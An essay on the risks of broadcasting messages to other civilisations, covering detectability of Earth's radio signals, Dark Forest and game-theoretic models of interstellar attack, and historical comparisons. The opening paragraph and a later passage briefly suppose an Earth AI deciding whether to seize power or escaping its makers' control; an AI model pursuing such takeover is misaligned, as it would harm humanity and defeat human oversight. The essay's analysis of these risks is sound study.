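They expect the warning to help people too. An AI deciding whether to seize power would have less to gain if other civilisations were already suspicious of its messages. The warning could also ask its recipients to treat any AI from Earth better if it had treated its makers well, which would give the AI a reason to spare us. They acknowledge that other civilisations might keep distrusting Earth even if people built a safe AI, and that the campaign would look odd enough to damage the credibility of people working on AI safety.

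They would aim first at distant civilisations, including clusters of stars in the Andromeda galaxy, because those would have the longest time to prepare, but a signal would be very hard to detect at that distance. According to *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2013), a receiver of one square kilometre could detect a steady tone from the Goldstone radar 90,000 light-years away. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a listener there would need roughly 770 square kilometres to detect the tone, and far more to read a message. An AI could do the same calculation and would have little reason to worry about listeners who had probably heard nothing.

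A warning to nearby stars would be easier to read, but it would hurt a settler who hoped to travel as data, because possible hosts who heeded it would refuse what that settler needs.

### What critics fear

Stephen Hawking gave the best-known description of the danger in a television series in April 2010. He imagined a civilisation that had used up its own world and lived in enormous ships. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking* quotes him describing "nomads, looking to conquer and colonize whatever planets they could reach". They would mine each planet for material to build more ships.

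Borisenko answers that aggression on Earth comes from competition for scarce resources, and that civilisations around different stars have no such resources in common. Travel between stars also costs so much that a raid would lose money. This is a good answer for a civilisation that only wants to talk, but a settler's plan assumes that a habitable planet is worth the cost of the voyage. The same may be true for the listener, and a civilisation that asks about habitable planets has probably revealed that it lives on one.

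In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) argue that the Great Silence, our failure to detect other civilisations, makes it unlikely that any civilisation is expanding exponentially across the galaxy. But one might be expanding only as fast as it can sustain. They think such a civilisation would probably consume Earth's resources, and destroy humanity if we got in its way.

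Visitors could also do harm without meaning to. Familiar pathogens are rarely both very contagious and very lethal, because such a disease dies out after killing its hosts. A disease from another planet would not have gone through that process here, and nobody would have any immunity. But microbes that evolved in alien hosts may be unable to infect anything on Earth. Baum and colleagues conclude that an alien disease would be devastating if it could infect us, but that there are good reasons to doubt it could. They add that a disease could cause famine by attacking only crops or livestock. They also advise senders to leave information about human biology out of messages, since a hostile listener could use it to design a weapon, though earlier messages included the structure of DNA.

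Only a physical meeting can spread disease, but a message can do harm from any distance. Turchin, like Hippke and Learned, has described messages containing programs that nobody could safely inspect. Baum and colleagues add a case in which a well-meaning sender describes its own biology so that we can protect ourselves, but somebody on Earth uses the description to make a pathogen.

Contact might also demoralise people. Stone-age societies have usually collapsed after meeting modern ones, and Baum and colleagues think the same could happen to us even if the other side were friendly and let us refuse its knowledge. They suggest a considerate civilisation would reveal itself gradually. Light-speed delay would slow any conversation, but a single long message could still deliver the whole shock at once.

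### A fight over the reply

After contact, people might do each other more harm than the aliens do. *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (Wisian, 2020) summarises Wisian and John Traphagan's argument that a message might contain technology that would let one country dominate the rest. Wisian supposes that about a dozen facilities in the world could exchange signals with another star. That is fewer targets than the American-led coalition decided to destroy in Iraq, so a superpower might think it could cut off everyone else's access and keep its own. The result could be a war between superpowers over information.

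Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) reply in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* that this would take a very unusual signal that met nine conditions. For example, it would have to be strong enough to carry a lot of information but so weak that only the largest telescopes could receive it. It would also have to contain physics powerful enough to decide a war but simple enough for us to use quickly, since even a textbook on nuclear weapons would have been useless to medieval scholars.

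Wright and colleagues also argue that a monopoly on contact would fail. The big telescopes are expensive because they can do many jobs. Once astronomers know a signal's direction and frequency, anyone can build a receiver for between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. An exchange with even the nearest star takes at least eight years, which gives rivals time to build one. States may also prefer prestige or influence to control. In *What Can SETI Scholars Learn from the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (2020), Traphagan suggested the pandemic as a case study for contact. Wright and colleagues draw a hopeful lesson from it, since some states gave away vaccines to gain influence.

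They agree with Wisian and Traphagan that a state might start a conflict merely because it believed a monopoly was possible. They therefore reject the pair's recommendation to guard telescopes like nuclear plants, which would make outsiders suspect a secret, and would publish all the data instead. The two sides still partly agree on access, because Wisian also wants international facilities whose data no partner can cut off.

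Wright and colleagues think broadcasting is riskier than listening in this respect. After a detection, states can still decide together who will answer. A broadcaster has already chosen itself as the speaker and written the first message, and other states may contest its right to do so.

A settler's broadcast would also meet several of the nine conditions on purpose, since the sender would choose a nearby star, ask for an answer, and teach the listener a language that people can read. The reply might give directions to a habitable planet, which two powers with starships could race to reach. The sender can remove most of its advantage by publishing the target and date of the broadcast, so that everyone knows where to point a telescope and when an answer could first arrive.

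### What the scenarios can and cannot tell us

Baum and colleagues collected possibilities like these from scientific papers and fiction and classed them as beneficial, neutral or harmful to humanity. So many were harmful that they divided that class into intentional and unintentional harm. They then split intentional harm by whether the aliens are selfish or universalist (valuing the same things wherever those things occur), and unintentional harm into physical hazards and dangerous information.

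They didn't separate harms that require a visit from harms that a signal can cause. The table includes this distinction because it matters to a broadcaster.

| Class | Scenarios | Could a signal alone cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | The discovery itself, talk about science, advice on avoiding catastrophe, solutions to problems on Earth | Yes |
| Beneficial | People defeat an attack | No |
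| Neutral | We never notice the aliens, or we find them dull or a mild nuisance | Sometimes |
| Harmful, selfish aliens | They eat, enslave or attack us | No |
| Harmful, universalist aliens | They remove us to make better use of our resources, or because we threaten others | No |
| Harmful by accident, physical | Disease, invasive species, crushing us by mistake, runaway AI or probes, a failed physics experiment | Only the runaway AI |
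| Harmful through information | Something like a computer virus, a biological hazard, demoralisation | Yes |

Most of the benefits of contact can arrive by signal, but most of the harms require someone or something to travel. A civilisation that only wants to talk would therefore avoid most of the harms, provided the other side can't or won't travel. Settlers would reintroduce the physical hazards by making the journey themselves.

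The paper's overview lists five ways contact could benefit us and fifteen ways it could harm us. Baum and colleagues warn that the large number of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely, because an author can change the count by dividing a category more finely. Listing hunger, poverty and disease separately, for example, would turn the single entry "Solutions to problems on Earth" into three without making contact any safer. To estimate probabilities, we would need to know how common each kind of civilisation is, and we have never observed an extraterrestrial civilisation.

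The paper doesn't estimate how large each gain or loss would be either. It leaves both tasks to a future risk analysis, which it suggests could start with physical models of how fast a civilisation can expand. Its list is meant as practice in recognising patterns, so that people are less likely to assume that contact must follow one favourite story. Even the list assumes that each encounter has a single outcome, although the paper notes that an alien civilisation may have factions that want different things from us.

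### The comparison with Columbus

Hawking's favourite comparison for a visit by aliens was the arrival of Columbus in America, which "didn't turn out very well for the Native Americans" (quoted in Khan, 2010, *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning*). The geographer Jared Diamond drew on similar history in 1999 when he called astronomers who were preparing to transmit "naïve, even dangerous" (quoted in Baum et al.).

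The comparison with Columbus and the Native Americans is right about unequal power. Anyone who can reach us is almost certainly more advanced than we are, so the outcome would depend mainly on what they wanted. Vakoch, who rejects the comparison, also expects us to be the younger partner. He objects that the Native Americans never invited Columbus, who came because he was already exploring. This shows that keeping quiet doesn't protect anyone from an explorer who is coming anyway, but not that an invitation is harmless.

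The comparison is much weaker on distance. Columbus crossed the Atlantic from the Canary Islands in about five weeks, and Spain sent a larger fleet the next year. A starship would probably take centuries, and so would its reinforcements. Nobody could run an empire with such delays. But distance gives less protection against migrants who never mean to go home, such as Hawking's nomads.

Europeans and Native Americans belonged to one species and could catch the same diseases, which caused many of the deaths after contact. Aliens would not share our biology or, probably, our microbes. Spain wanted gold and labour, but nothing material is likely to be worth shipping between stars, and a civilisation that can travel there should have machines that work better than captives. Land is the one thing that might still attract settlers, although visitors whose bodies work differently from ours may find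 Earth as unsuitable as we would find their planet.

Earlier students of SETI were cautious about such comparisons. According to Wright and colleagues, the report of NASA workshops held in 1991 and 1992 pointed out that many contacts between human societies had benefited both sides, and that no past event exactly matches the discovery of aliens. The ethicist Julian Savulescu, responding to Hawking, also notes that aliens might be thoroughly different from us.

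A civilisation that broadcasts in order to settle other planets is more like Columbus than the Native Americans, because it is looking for land and asking the people who live there where to find it. Critics usually make the opposite comparison. If the listeners have radio but no starships, as humans do today, they are the ones with reason to be afraid.

### Whose good counts

Baum and colleagues consider only how contact would affect humanity, which they say kept the paper short. They call the effects on everyone else an important subject for future work. A civilisation seeking planets to settle has to consider those effects too, because its broadcast may harm the civilisation that receives it.

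Wisian and Traphagan's fear applies to the listeners too. If their planet has several rival powers, these might go to war over a message that promised one of them an advantage. The message might also demoralise the listeners, or frighten them into spending heavily on defence against settlers who never come. Answering would expose them to a civilisation that has announced it wants planets. The listeners didn't agree to any of this, and the sender can't undo it. James_Miller and avturchin describe a greater danger. If a civilisation later builds an AI that it can't control, the listeners it has taught to read its messages become easier targets for that AI.

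A universalist listener that values civilisations might also endanger the settler, since it might destroy one civilisation to protect the rest. Baum and colleagues think it would be most tempted to strike early, before its target had spread, so they advise humanity not to look like a rapidly expanding civilisation. A request for planets to settle would go directly against this advice. The settler could conceal its purpose, but it would then risk being caught in a lie, which they also warn against.

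Settlers who are also universalists would count every life equally. None of these papers works out what that means for settlement, but some implications follow easily. Settling an empty planet adds new lives and takes nobody's home. If settlers displace an equal number of residents whose lives were just as good, the new lives only replace the old ones, and the killing and suffering are a net loss. Equal concern therefore removes the usual reason for settling an inhabited planet.

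By the same reasoning, if aliens displaced us and lived well on Earth, an impartial observer who counted only the total of good lives would consider that a smaller loss than a dead planet. Many people would reject this, because creating one person does not make up for killing another, and because a whole culture would vanish. They could still count alien lives equally while denying that one population can replace another, which gives them an even stronger objection to displacing anyone.

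People disagree even about the value of the lives we have now. Mounk thinks most humans lead worthwhile lives, and he opposes risking eight billion of them for the chance of something better. Vakoch replied that when a speaker made a similar argument at a conference in Bern, a participant from a poorer country turned to him in disbelief at the claim that most people live well. Listeners on another planet might be just as divided about what a stranger's offer was worth to them, and the settler cannot consult them before transmitting.

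Equal concern also weakens one of the main reasons for settling, which is insurance against extinction. A civilisation's survival matters enormously if it is the only one in the galaxy, but if there are many, intelligent life will continue even if one dies out. A broadcast can bring a reply only if somebody else exists, so it is most likely to help where, on an impartial view, the insurance is worth least. The people who would die with their planet still have an excellent reason to want a second one, but they would have to justify the risk to their listeners by their own need, without claiming to be saving intelligent life as a whole.

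## Whether a broadcast reveals anything not already visible

A broadcast adds to a civilisation's danger only if it gives a listener new information. Supporters of transmitting often argue that it can't, because Earth has long been detectable. Critics answer that our signals are too weak for anyone to have noticed. Much of this dispute comes from failing to distinguish between signs that a planet is habitable, that it has life, and that its inhabitants have technology. Earth began to show each of these signs at a very different time.

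### What Earth has revealed, and since when

| Fact about Earth | Visible since | How far the evidence has travelled |
|---|---|---|
| It is habitable | At least 3.5 billion years ago | Across the whole galaxy |
| It has life | Between 2.4 billion and 200 million years ago | Across the whole galaxy |
| It has technology | About a century ago | About 100 light-years |

Kaltenegger and Faherty (2021), in *Past, Present and Future Stars that can see Earth*, cite evidence that life began between 3.8 and 3.5 billion years ago, so Earth has been habitable for at least that long. Authors disagree about when its life became visible. Haqq-Misra and colleagues date the rise of oxygen to 2.4 billion years ago, Kaltenegger and Faherty think an observer could have recognised a living planet for about a billion years, and Zaitsev claims only that oxygen has been visible for more than 200 million. The difference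 doesn't matter for this argument, because light crosses the galaxy in 100,000 years. Even on Zaitsev's figure, light showing Earth's oxygen has had two thousand times as long as it needs to make that crossing.

Technology has a less definite starting date. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, mention that hunters may have lowered the methane in Earth's air 12,800 years ago by wiping out large animals, and that early farming may have changed its methane and carbon dioxide six or seven thousand years ago. Scientists still debate whether people caused these changes, so a distant astronomer could hardly take them for signs of technology. Clear evidence of technology began with radio. An observer 1,000 light-years away sees Earth as it was in the eleventh century, and so can know that it has life but can't yet see clear evidence of technology.

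To see the oxygen, an observer needs the right telescope and, with instruments like ours, must also be where Earth can be seen passing in front of the Sun. Kaltenegger and Faherty searched about 302,000 catalogued stars within 326 light-years and found 1,402 that have this view now and another 313 that had it at some time in the past 5,000 years. Radio waves from Earth have reached 75 of these stars. TRAPPIST-1, the star to which Lexington sent its tourism message, will not have the view for about 1,600 years.

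A civilisation whose telescopes can photograph planets directly doesn't need this alignment. Any civilisation that can travel between stars can presumably build such a telescope, so we should assume that any in the galaxy that could reach Earth could have detected life here if it looked.

### How far away others could detect our technology

The distance at which a signal can be detected depends on the receiver as well as the transmitter. Sheikh and colleagues asked how far away humanity could detect itself with present or planned instruments. For radio, they assumed an hour of listening with the first phase of the Square Kilometre Array. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (Fan, Wright and Lazio, 2025) considers the network of large dishes that NASA uses to command its distant spacecraft, and assumes half an hour of listening with the 100-metre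 Green Bank Telescope. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assumed a receiver with a collecting area of one square kilometre.

The table gives their results. The last two rows come from Billingham and Benford, who calculated how far away a listener could be and still detect the energy of a 1999 message from Evpatoria, without being able to read the message.

| Emission | Receiver | Detection distance (light-years) |
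|---|---|---|
| City lights | Planned 6-metre space telescope, 300 hours | 0.04 |
| Mobile-phone masts | Square Kilometre Array, first phase | 4.0 |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mostly from burning fuel | Planned 6-metre space telescope, 300 hours | 5.7 |
| Deep Space Network | Green Bank Telescope | 23 |
| Deep Space Network | Square Kilometre Array, first phase | 65 |
| One television station's carrier wave | One square kilometre | 50 |
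| American missile-warning radar | One square kilometre | 60,000 |
| Arecibo planetary radar | Square Kilometre Array, first phase | 12,000 |
| Arecibo planetary radar | One square kilometre | 200,000 |
| Evpatoria message, energy only | 70-metre dish, 4 hours | 108 |
| Evpatoria message, energy only | Receiver like the Square Kilometre Array, 4 hours | 648 |

Somebody at these distances could detect the signals once they arrive. Astronomers first bounced radar off Venus in 1961, so no planetary radar signal has yet travelled more than about 65 light-years.

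The range varies so much mainly because of bandwidth, the spread of frequencies that a signal occupies. A receiver tuned to a wider band picks up more noise, so a signal concentrated at one frequency stands out much further away than an equally powerful one that is spread out. In the formula that Haqq-Misra and colleagues use, the range is proportional to

√(PG / Bν),

where P is the transmitter's power, G is the antenna's gain, B is the bandwidth and ν is the frequency.

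Mobile phone signals are harder to detect because their power is spread over a large bandwidth. In *Simulation of the Earth's radio-leakage from mobile towers*, Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur (2023) estimated that the world's phone masts together send up to 4 billion watts towards a star 8.3 light-years away. But the signal is spread over 20 million hertz, and it would have to be about 3,600 times stronger for the Green Bank Telescope to detect it from 10 light-years. The detection distance of 4.0 light-years in the table looks too high, since Sheikh and colleagues' own formula gives about 0.8 for a signal that wide. Both distances are shorter than the 4.2 light-years to the nearest star.

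The two papers on the Deep Space Network differ on how powerful its transmissions are. Fan and colleagues' inputs imply an effective radiated power of about 420 billion watts, more than 400 times the figure Sheikh and colleagues give. However, Sheikh and colleagues also assume a far narrower signal, which nearly offsets the lower power. Combining the signal assumed by Fan and colleagues with the receiver assumed by Sheikh and colleagues gives a detection range of about 97 light-years, so the estimate of 65 light-years is at least roughly right.

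Military radar is the most doubtful entry in the table. Its range of 60,000 light-years assumes that all the power falls within a tenth of a hertz. Billingham and Benford point out that frequency-hopping radars, which they consider undetectable from other stars, have replaced the powerful radars of the Cold War. If the same power were spread over a million hertz, the formula would give a range of about 19 light-years. Sheikh and colleagues place aircraft and military radars between phone masts and the Deep Space Network in power, but don't calculate a distance for either type of radar. Airport radar needs much less range than missile-warning radar, so Haqq-Misra and colleagues leave it out as too weak to matter.

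Supporters and critics of broadcasting nearly agree on how detectable our television signals are. Billingham and Benford, who oppose broadcasting for now, calculate that a listener 50 light-years away would need about one square kilometre of antenna to detect our leakage. At their price of 2,400 dollars per square metre, it would cost 2.4 billion dollars, which is little for a civilisation that can build starships. Television is also becoming harder to detect as viewers move to cable and the internet and broadcasters put less power into the carrier wave. The strongest signals are now moving away from Earth in a shell, with weaker ones behind them.

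### Is radar a million times easier to find?

Zaitsev's best-known argument compares deliberate messages with planetary radar, which astronomers use to track planets and asteroids. Zaitsev (2008), in *Detection Probability of Terrestrial Radio Signals by a Hostile Super-civilization*, counted about 1,400 sets of radar transmissions, which together had covered about 0.2% of the sky. The radars had covered 2,000 times as much sky as the 16 sets of deliberate messages and had transmitted for 500 times as long. He multiplied the two ratios and concluded that a hostile civilisation was a million times more likely to detect the radar than the messages. On this view, anyone who fears discovery should ban radar first, but that would not be sensible because radar helps protect Earth from asteroids.

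Multiplying 2,000 by 500 to get odds of a million to one counts the same advantage twice, and no listener faces those odds. A listener who watches the Sun continuously will detect any strong enough beam that ever crosses its star. Only the area of sky the beams cover matters for that listener, so radar is 2,000 times more likely than deliberate broadcasts to reveal Earth. A listener who looks once, at a random moment, has to be in the beam at that moment. The chance of that depends on how long the transmitters run and how wide their beams are, not on how many places they point at, so radar is about 500 times more likely to reveal Earth.

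Both ratios also assume that the listener could be anywhere. Zaitsev defends this by arguing that a dangerous civilisation may live anywhere, so aimed messages would be no worse than unaimed radar. But a settler chooses which stars to address, and could broadcast to all of the roughly 360 stars within 32 light-years. Radar beams that cover 0.2% of the sky will on average have crossed fewer than one of those stars.

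Billingham and Benford assume that the Arecibo radar's beam covered a hundred-thousandth of the sky and that about 2,000 reasonably Sun-like stars lie within 100 light-years, so that 2% of the places it could point contained one. The radar sent its most detectable kind of signal for only about an hour a year, or a ten-thousandth of the time, while operators set it up. They therefore estimate a one in half a million chance that it was sending such a signal towards one of these stars at any given moment. The beam width they describe would cover a fortieth as much sky as they assume, which makes the chance smaller still. They add that the radar mostly pointed along the plane of the planets' orbits, where there are asteroids to track, and held each signal for only about a minute.

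The estimate is the chance that a star is in the beam at one random moment, so the chance that the beam reaches a watcher at some point over decades is higher. Even so, a watcher who caught a single radar pulse would have trouble using it, because astronomers don't believe a signal until it repeats, and a radar following an asteroid is unlikely to point at the same spot in the sky again.

The Deep Space Network fits this reply less well, because its dishes transmit towards the same few planets year after year. Fan and colleagues went through 20 years of its schedules and found that 79% of the transmission time was aimed within 5 degrees of the plane of Earth's orbit. The dishes were transmitting towards Mars 77% of the time. An observer for whom Earth and Mars line up would therefore probably be in the beam, and could calculate the date of the next alignment.

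Few observers would have been in the network's beams. Fan and colleagues estimate that the beams covered about 15% of the sky in those 20 years, but their separate figures for directions near the plane and away from it add up to only about 10%. At those percentages, the beams would have reached between 13 and 19 of the 128 star systems within 23 light-years. The average point on the sky was in a beam for 0.65 minutes a year. One four-hour message from Evpatoria gave its target as much time as the network would give an average star in about 370 years, and the signal was also a few times stronger. Broadcasting to a star for an hour every day would give it more than 30,000 times the network's average exposure.

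Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that brief or weak messages add no real exposure and can continue. They compare the volumes of space in which somebody could detect each kind of signal, allowing for how much of the time the transmitter is on. By their figures, the Evpatoria transmitter covers about a hundredth of the volume covered by one television carrier if it transmits a thousandth of the time, and ten times television's volume if it transmits all the time. Gertz proposes a similar dividing line. According to Cortellesi, he wants governments to forbid deliberate signals to other stars that are stronger than a television broadcast.

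A broadcast seeking planets to settle would have to be strong and repeated to get an answer, so it would be easier to detect than the radio signals a civilisation already leaks. A listener who picked up leaked radar or a television carrier would learn that somebody has radio, but one who received a request for habitable planets would also learn that the sender hopes to expand.

### What this means for a settler

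*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (Haqq-Misra, 2018) sets out the usual argument that, because Earth is visible, advanced civilisations should already have detected us, so any harm they could do should already have happened. *SETI, METI, and Existential Risk* (Nielsen, 2013) adds a reason to think they would have detected technology as well as life. After finding an interesting atmosphere, they would point their best antennas at the planet, and a civilisation with the resources of a whole planetary system could easily build an antenna for the purpose.

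Earth's survival so far is good evidence about listeners who want living or habitable planets, since they have had hundreds of millions of years to come. It is much weaker evidence about those who would act only on learning of technology. A signal takes one year to cover each light-year, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes ten years to cover the same distance. If our detectable radio began in about 1930, only a ship from within nine light-years could have arrived by now. Earth's survival is also less reassuring than it looks, because if somebody had settled the planet a billion years ago, humans would never have evolved to consider the question.

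The added danger from any one listener can be written as

(1 − k) × b × a,

where k is the chance that it already knows about the sender's technology, b is the chance that it notices the broadcast, and a is the chance that this knowledge makes it do harm it would not otherwise have done. Supporters of broadcasting argue that k is close to 1, and critics that it is close to 0.

For an expansionist civilisation that takes any habitable planet it can find, *a* is close to zero whatever the value of *k*. Such a civilisation already has a reason to come to Earth, and a broadcast does not strengthen that reason, though it might change when or how the civilisation comes. The danger comes from a listener that ignores microbes but fears rivals. It may have known about Earth's oxygen for a million years and done nothing, and the broadcast would be the first thing to concern it.

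Whether a broadcast reveals anything new also depends on distance. Within about 50 light-years, a civilisation able to send a ship here would have the resources to detect our television, so k may be high if it has looked. Further away, our leakage soon becomes too faint for a one-square-kilometre receiver, but a broadcast can still be detected beyond its target. By Billingham and Benford's figures, an array that could read the slowest 1999 message from 19 light-years away could notice it from 648. A broadcast therefore exposes a would-be settler to civilisations much further away than those it can usefully question.

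The beam is narrow, so it would reach few stars other than its target. Evpatoria's beam would be only about 0.6 light-years wide after 648 light-years. If stars are as common along its path as they are near the Sun, about one beam in seven would contain a second star. Broadcasting to all 70 or so candidate planets within 32 light-years would therefore expose the settler to about ten additional stars.

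A civilisation that plans to launch ships may soon reveal itself anyway. Billingham and Benford expect that microwave beams for moving power and pushing spacecraft would reach an effective radiated power of about 10^17 watts, thousands of times that of the Arecibo radar. A civilisation that drives a light sail with such a beam has to aim it at the destination, and most of the beam would miss the sail and travel on towards the star. Broadcasting first would mainly reveal such a civilisation sooner. But a broadcast would expose a civilisation that could otherwise have stayed hidden because its ships were quieter or because it might still decide to stay at home.

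## How a civilisation that hears might act

A broadcast that tells a listener something new is harmful only if the listener acts on it. Nobody has seen a civilisation make that choice, so people have tried to predict it from evolution, game theory and simulations. Some conclude that a frightened listener might well attack. Others reply that attacking would be too dangerous because other civilisations might be watching.

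### Selection against the conspicuous

In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), the physicist Adrian Kent suggests that species might be silent without choosing to be. If life has evolved on many planets, species from different planets have met fairly often, and these meetings have often ended in extinction, then the survivors would mostly be hard to notice. Some would have hidden on purpose, and others would have lacked the intelligence or interest to announce themselves.

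Species on Earth don't usually succeed by hiding from their competitors, but Kent thinks space may be different because inhabited planets are probably very far apart. A predator may have no easy way to find one unless its residents reveal it, so staying unnoticed would be by far the best defence. This premise is weaker than it was when he wrote in 2005, because a civilisation with good telescopes can find living planets by their oxygen, but it still applies to a predator looking for technology.

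Kent also noticed a problem with his own argument. A predator that destroys a conspicuous species shows anyone watching that a predator is nearby, and a stronger one may come looking for it. If that danger deters all predators, conspicuous species survive and the galaxy should be full of broadcasters. Kent answers that species probably vary, with some attacking anything they notice, some waiting to see whether others attack, and some only hiding. He therefore claims only that selection has made conspicuous species much rarer, and he admits that even this may be wrong.

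His most worrying point for a settler is that even neighbours who want nothing from it might attack it. A species that lives by hiding may fear that a noisy neighbour will attract predators. Moving away might also attract attention, so destroying the neighbour could seem safer than leaving it alone. A settler broadcasting to the nearest stars would be such a neighbour.

Kent considers three reasons to be less afraid. Advanced species may have learned to respect one another, but he points out that anything alive has presumably evolved to compete. Calling openly may show that the caller is peaceful, but aggressors on Earth have seldom cared whether a weaker group was peaceful. Conquest may not be worth an advanced civilisation's trouble, but it might also be so easy that a few individuals could do it in their spare time.

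He adds that what matters is the chance that aliens do harm given that they have received the message. If nobody receives it, the broadcast brings neither harm nor benefit. This is the right way to compare the danger with the hoped-for reply, because a supporter of broadcasting can't dismiss the danger by saying that probably nobody is out there without making the benefit equally unlikely.

### The Dark Forest argument

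The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin gave the case for silence its popular name in *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who can't see one another. The argument has four premises:

1. Survival is a civilisation's first need.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Neither side can find out what the other intends, or what the other believes about its own intentions. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion.
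4. A weak civilisation can overtake a strong one very quickly, in what Liu calls a technological explosion.

He concludes that a civilisation should immediately destroy any other it finds, and should hide to avoid being destroyed itself. Mind Matters (2021) recounts that even benevolent civilisations might attack before finding out whether the other is hostile.

The second premise is the most doubtful, because civilisations around different stars may go a very long time before they need the same matter. The third premise is much stronger, because an answer takes decades to arrive and may be a lie.

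The fourth premise matters most when the listener can't react quickly. As an extreme case, *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) describes a hypothetical civilisation that lives on ships moving so close to the speed of light that time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside. Its members could cross the galaxy within a human lifetime, but a century of technical progress on a planet would take less than four days by their clocks. Such ships are also easy to destroy. Reiss and Feng think this gives their crews a strong motive to behave as the Dark Forest argument predicts.

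The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, that a strike takes few resources, works reliably and is safe for the attacker. Most of the good objections are to this premise.

### A game of mutual fear

In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) give a reason to think that suspicion would last. They draw on the view in philosophy of language that words get their meaning from use in a shared context. People can learn an unknown language from scratch only by interacting with its speakers and seeing what they do when they talk. Two civilisations that only exchange signals can't do this, so neither could reassure the other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that fear may then push both into a Hobbesian trap, in which each attacks because it expects the other to.

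*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) starts from a game about the United States and the Soviet Union and discusses in words how it extends to aliens. The payoffs below only illustrate how such a game works. Each civilisation chooses whether to wait or strike without knowing the other's choice, and the table shows how good each result is for the civilisation choosing.

| | The other waits | The other strikes |
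|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 9 | 2 |

Both civilisations do best if neither attacks. A civilisation that destroys a peaceful neighbour does slightly worse, because it uses resources on the weapon and loses a possible friend. One that waits while the other strikes loses everything, and if both strike, each has a small chance of surviving.

Peace and war are both stable outcomes, because neither side gains by striking if both expect peace, or by waiting if both expect war. If a civilisation thinks the other will strike with probability p, waiting is worth 10(1 − p) on average and striking is worth 9(1 − p) + 2p, so striking is better whenever p is more than one third. A civilisation with no idea what the other will do might put p at a half, and would then strike. Game theorists call war the risk-dominant outcome here, meaning the one reached when each side thinks the other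 is equally likely to strike or wait.

The trap depends on how much a civilisation loses by destroying a peaceful neighbour, which is 1 here, and how much a strike helps if the neighbour is striking too, which is 2. The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the two, 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%. If a civilisation valued its neighbour more, so that destroying it left a payoff of 5 instead of 9, the threshold would rise to 5/7, or about 71%, and waiting would be the safer choice.

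The threshold rises to 100% if striking gives the striker no protection. This may be realistic when the neighbour's weapon is already on its way, because destroying the neighbour's planet doesn't stop the weapon. A strike helps only if it arrives before the neighbour has decided to attack, so the listener has to guess what its neighbour will want centuries from now.

Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated that kind of guess in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*. Each simulated civilisation has a technology level that grows slowly, then fast, then slowly again, and a higher level lets it see and strike further. It can attack, hide or do nothing. A stronger attacker destroys a weaker target. A destroyed civilisation loses one point, and an attacker loses an amount that mainly represents its moral objection to killing.

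Selfish civilisations in the simulations always produced a warlike universe. Civilisations that disliked destroying others sometimes struck first too, if they were unsure what a growing neighbour would want later. The second result is the closest thing to a test of Liu's claim about kind civilisations, and it supports the claim. But attacks in the model arrive instantly and never leave survivors. The civilisations also know where all the others are, and they never retaliate for its own sake. These assumptions make striking much more attractive than it would be in a real galaxy.

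### Whether to transmit at all

These games begin after one civilisation has found another. *The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence* (de Vladar, 2012) models the earlier choice between only listening and also broadcasting. Broadcasting reduces the sender's payoff by c, and a hostile listener that exploits the sender reduces that payoff by a further e. Two civilisations that broadcast to each other each gain ρ.

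| Our choice | They only listen | They broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Listen only | 0 | 1 + c |
| Broadcast, and they are friendly | −c | ρ |
| Broadcast, and they are hostile | −c − e | ρ |

If ρ is less than 1 + c, listening is better whatever the others do, so everyone listens and nobody hears anything. This is the SETI paradox in the form of a prisoner's dilemma. If ρ is greater, a civilisation does better to answer a broadcaster and to stay quiet among listeners, so universal silence and universal conversation are both stable. De Vladar calls the game with hostile civilisations a prisoner's dilemma without requiring that ρ be less than 1 + c, although in one of his examples ρ is 200 and c is 1.

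Now let r be the share of civilisations that are friendly and q the share that broadcast. Broadcasting does better on average only if

q > [e(1 − r) + c] / [e(1 − r) + ρ − 1].

With his values, including e = 1,000, and half of all civilisations friendly, a settler should broadcast only if at least 72% of civilisations already do. If 99% were friendly, the threshold would still be about 5%. The Great Silence suggests that few nearby civilisations are broadcasting, so on this calculation a settler should keep quiet.

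De Vladar nevertheless supports occasional broadcasting. He doesn't know r or q, so he averages over their possible values and concludes that a civilisation should broadcast to a fraction of about 2(c + 1)/e of the stars it searches. He values the loss from hostile contact at about 10 trillion dollars, ten times a common estimate of the cost of the Iraq war, which makes the fraction one star in every 10,000 to 100,000. At that rate, a settler interested in the 360 or so stars within 32 light-years would probably not broadcast to any of them.

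Oddly, the rule makes broadcasting less frequent as the reward grows, and once ρ exceeds a sixth of e, the civilisation should never broadcast. This happens because the rule chooses the frequency that makes the payoff equal whether or not conditions favour broadcasting, rather than the one with the highest average payoff. A settler who would gain more from a reply than an astronomer would has no good reason to broadcast less often. The 10 trillion dollars assigned to the loss of a civilisation is also far too low, since humanity now produces about ten times as much every year. The comparison of payoffs is more useful than the recommended frequency.

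### Witnesses nobody has seen

Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that an attacker also has to consider civilisations it has never detected, which may see the attack and respond. As Dam recounts, Korhonen writes the chance of punishment as one minus the product of four probabilities, roughly the chances that the attacker has identified its target, hits it and destroys it, and that no other civilisation responds. If each is 95%, the product is 81%, so the attacker has a 19% chance of punishment.

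In the game of mutual fear, if striking carries a 19% chance of losing everything, the payoff of 9 falls to about 7.3 and the payoff of 2 to about 1.6. The threshold for striking then rises from 33% to 62%, and waiting becomes the safer choice. In Kuusela and Roy's summary of the case for deterrence, the target may also have become stronger than the attacker by the time the attack arrives, and survivors may want revenge.

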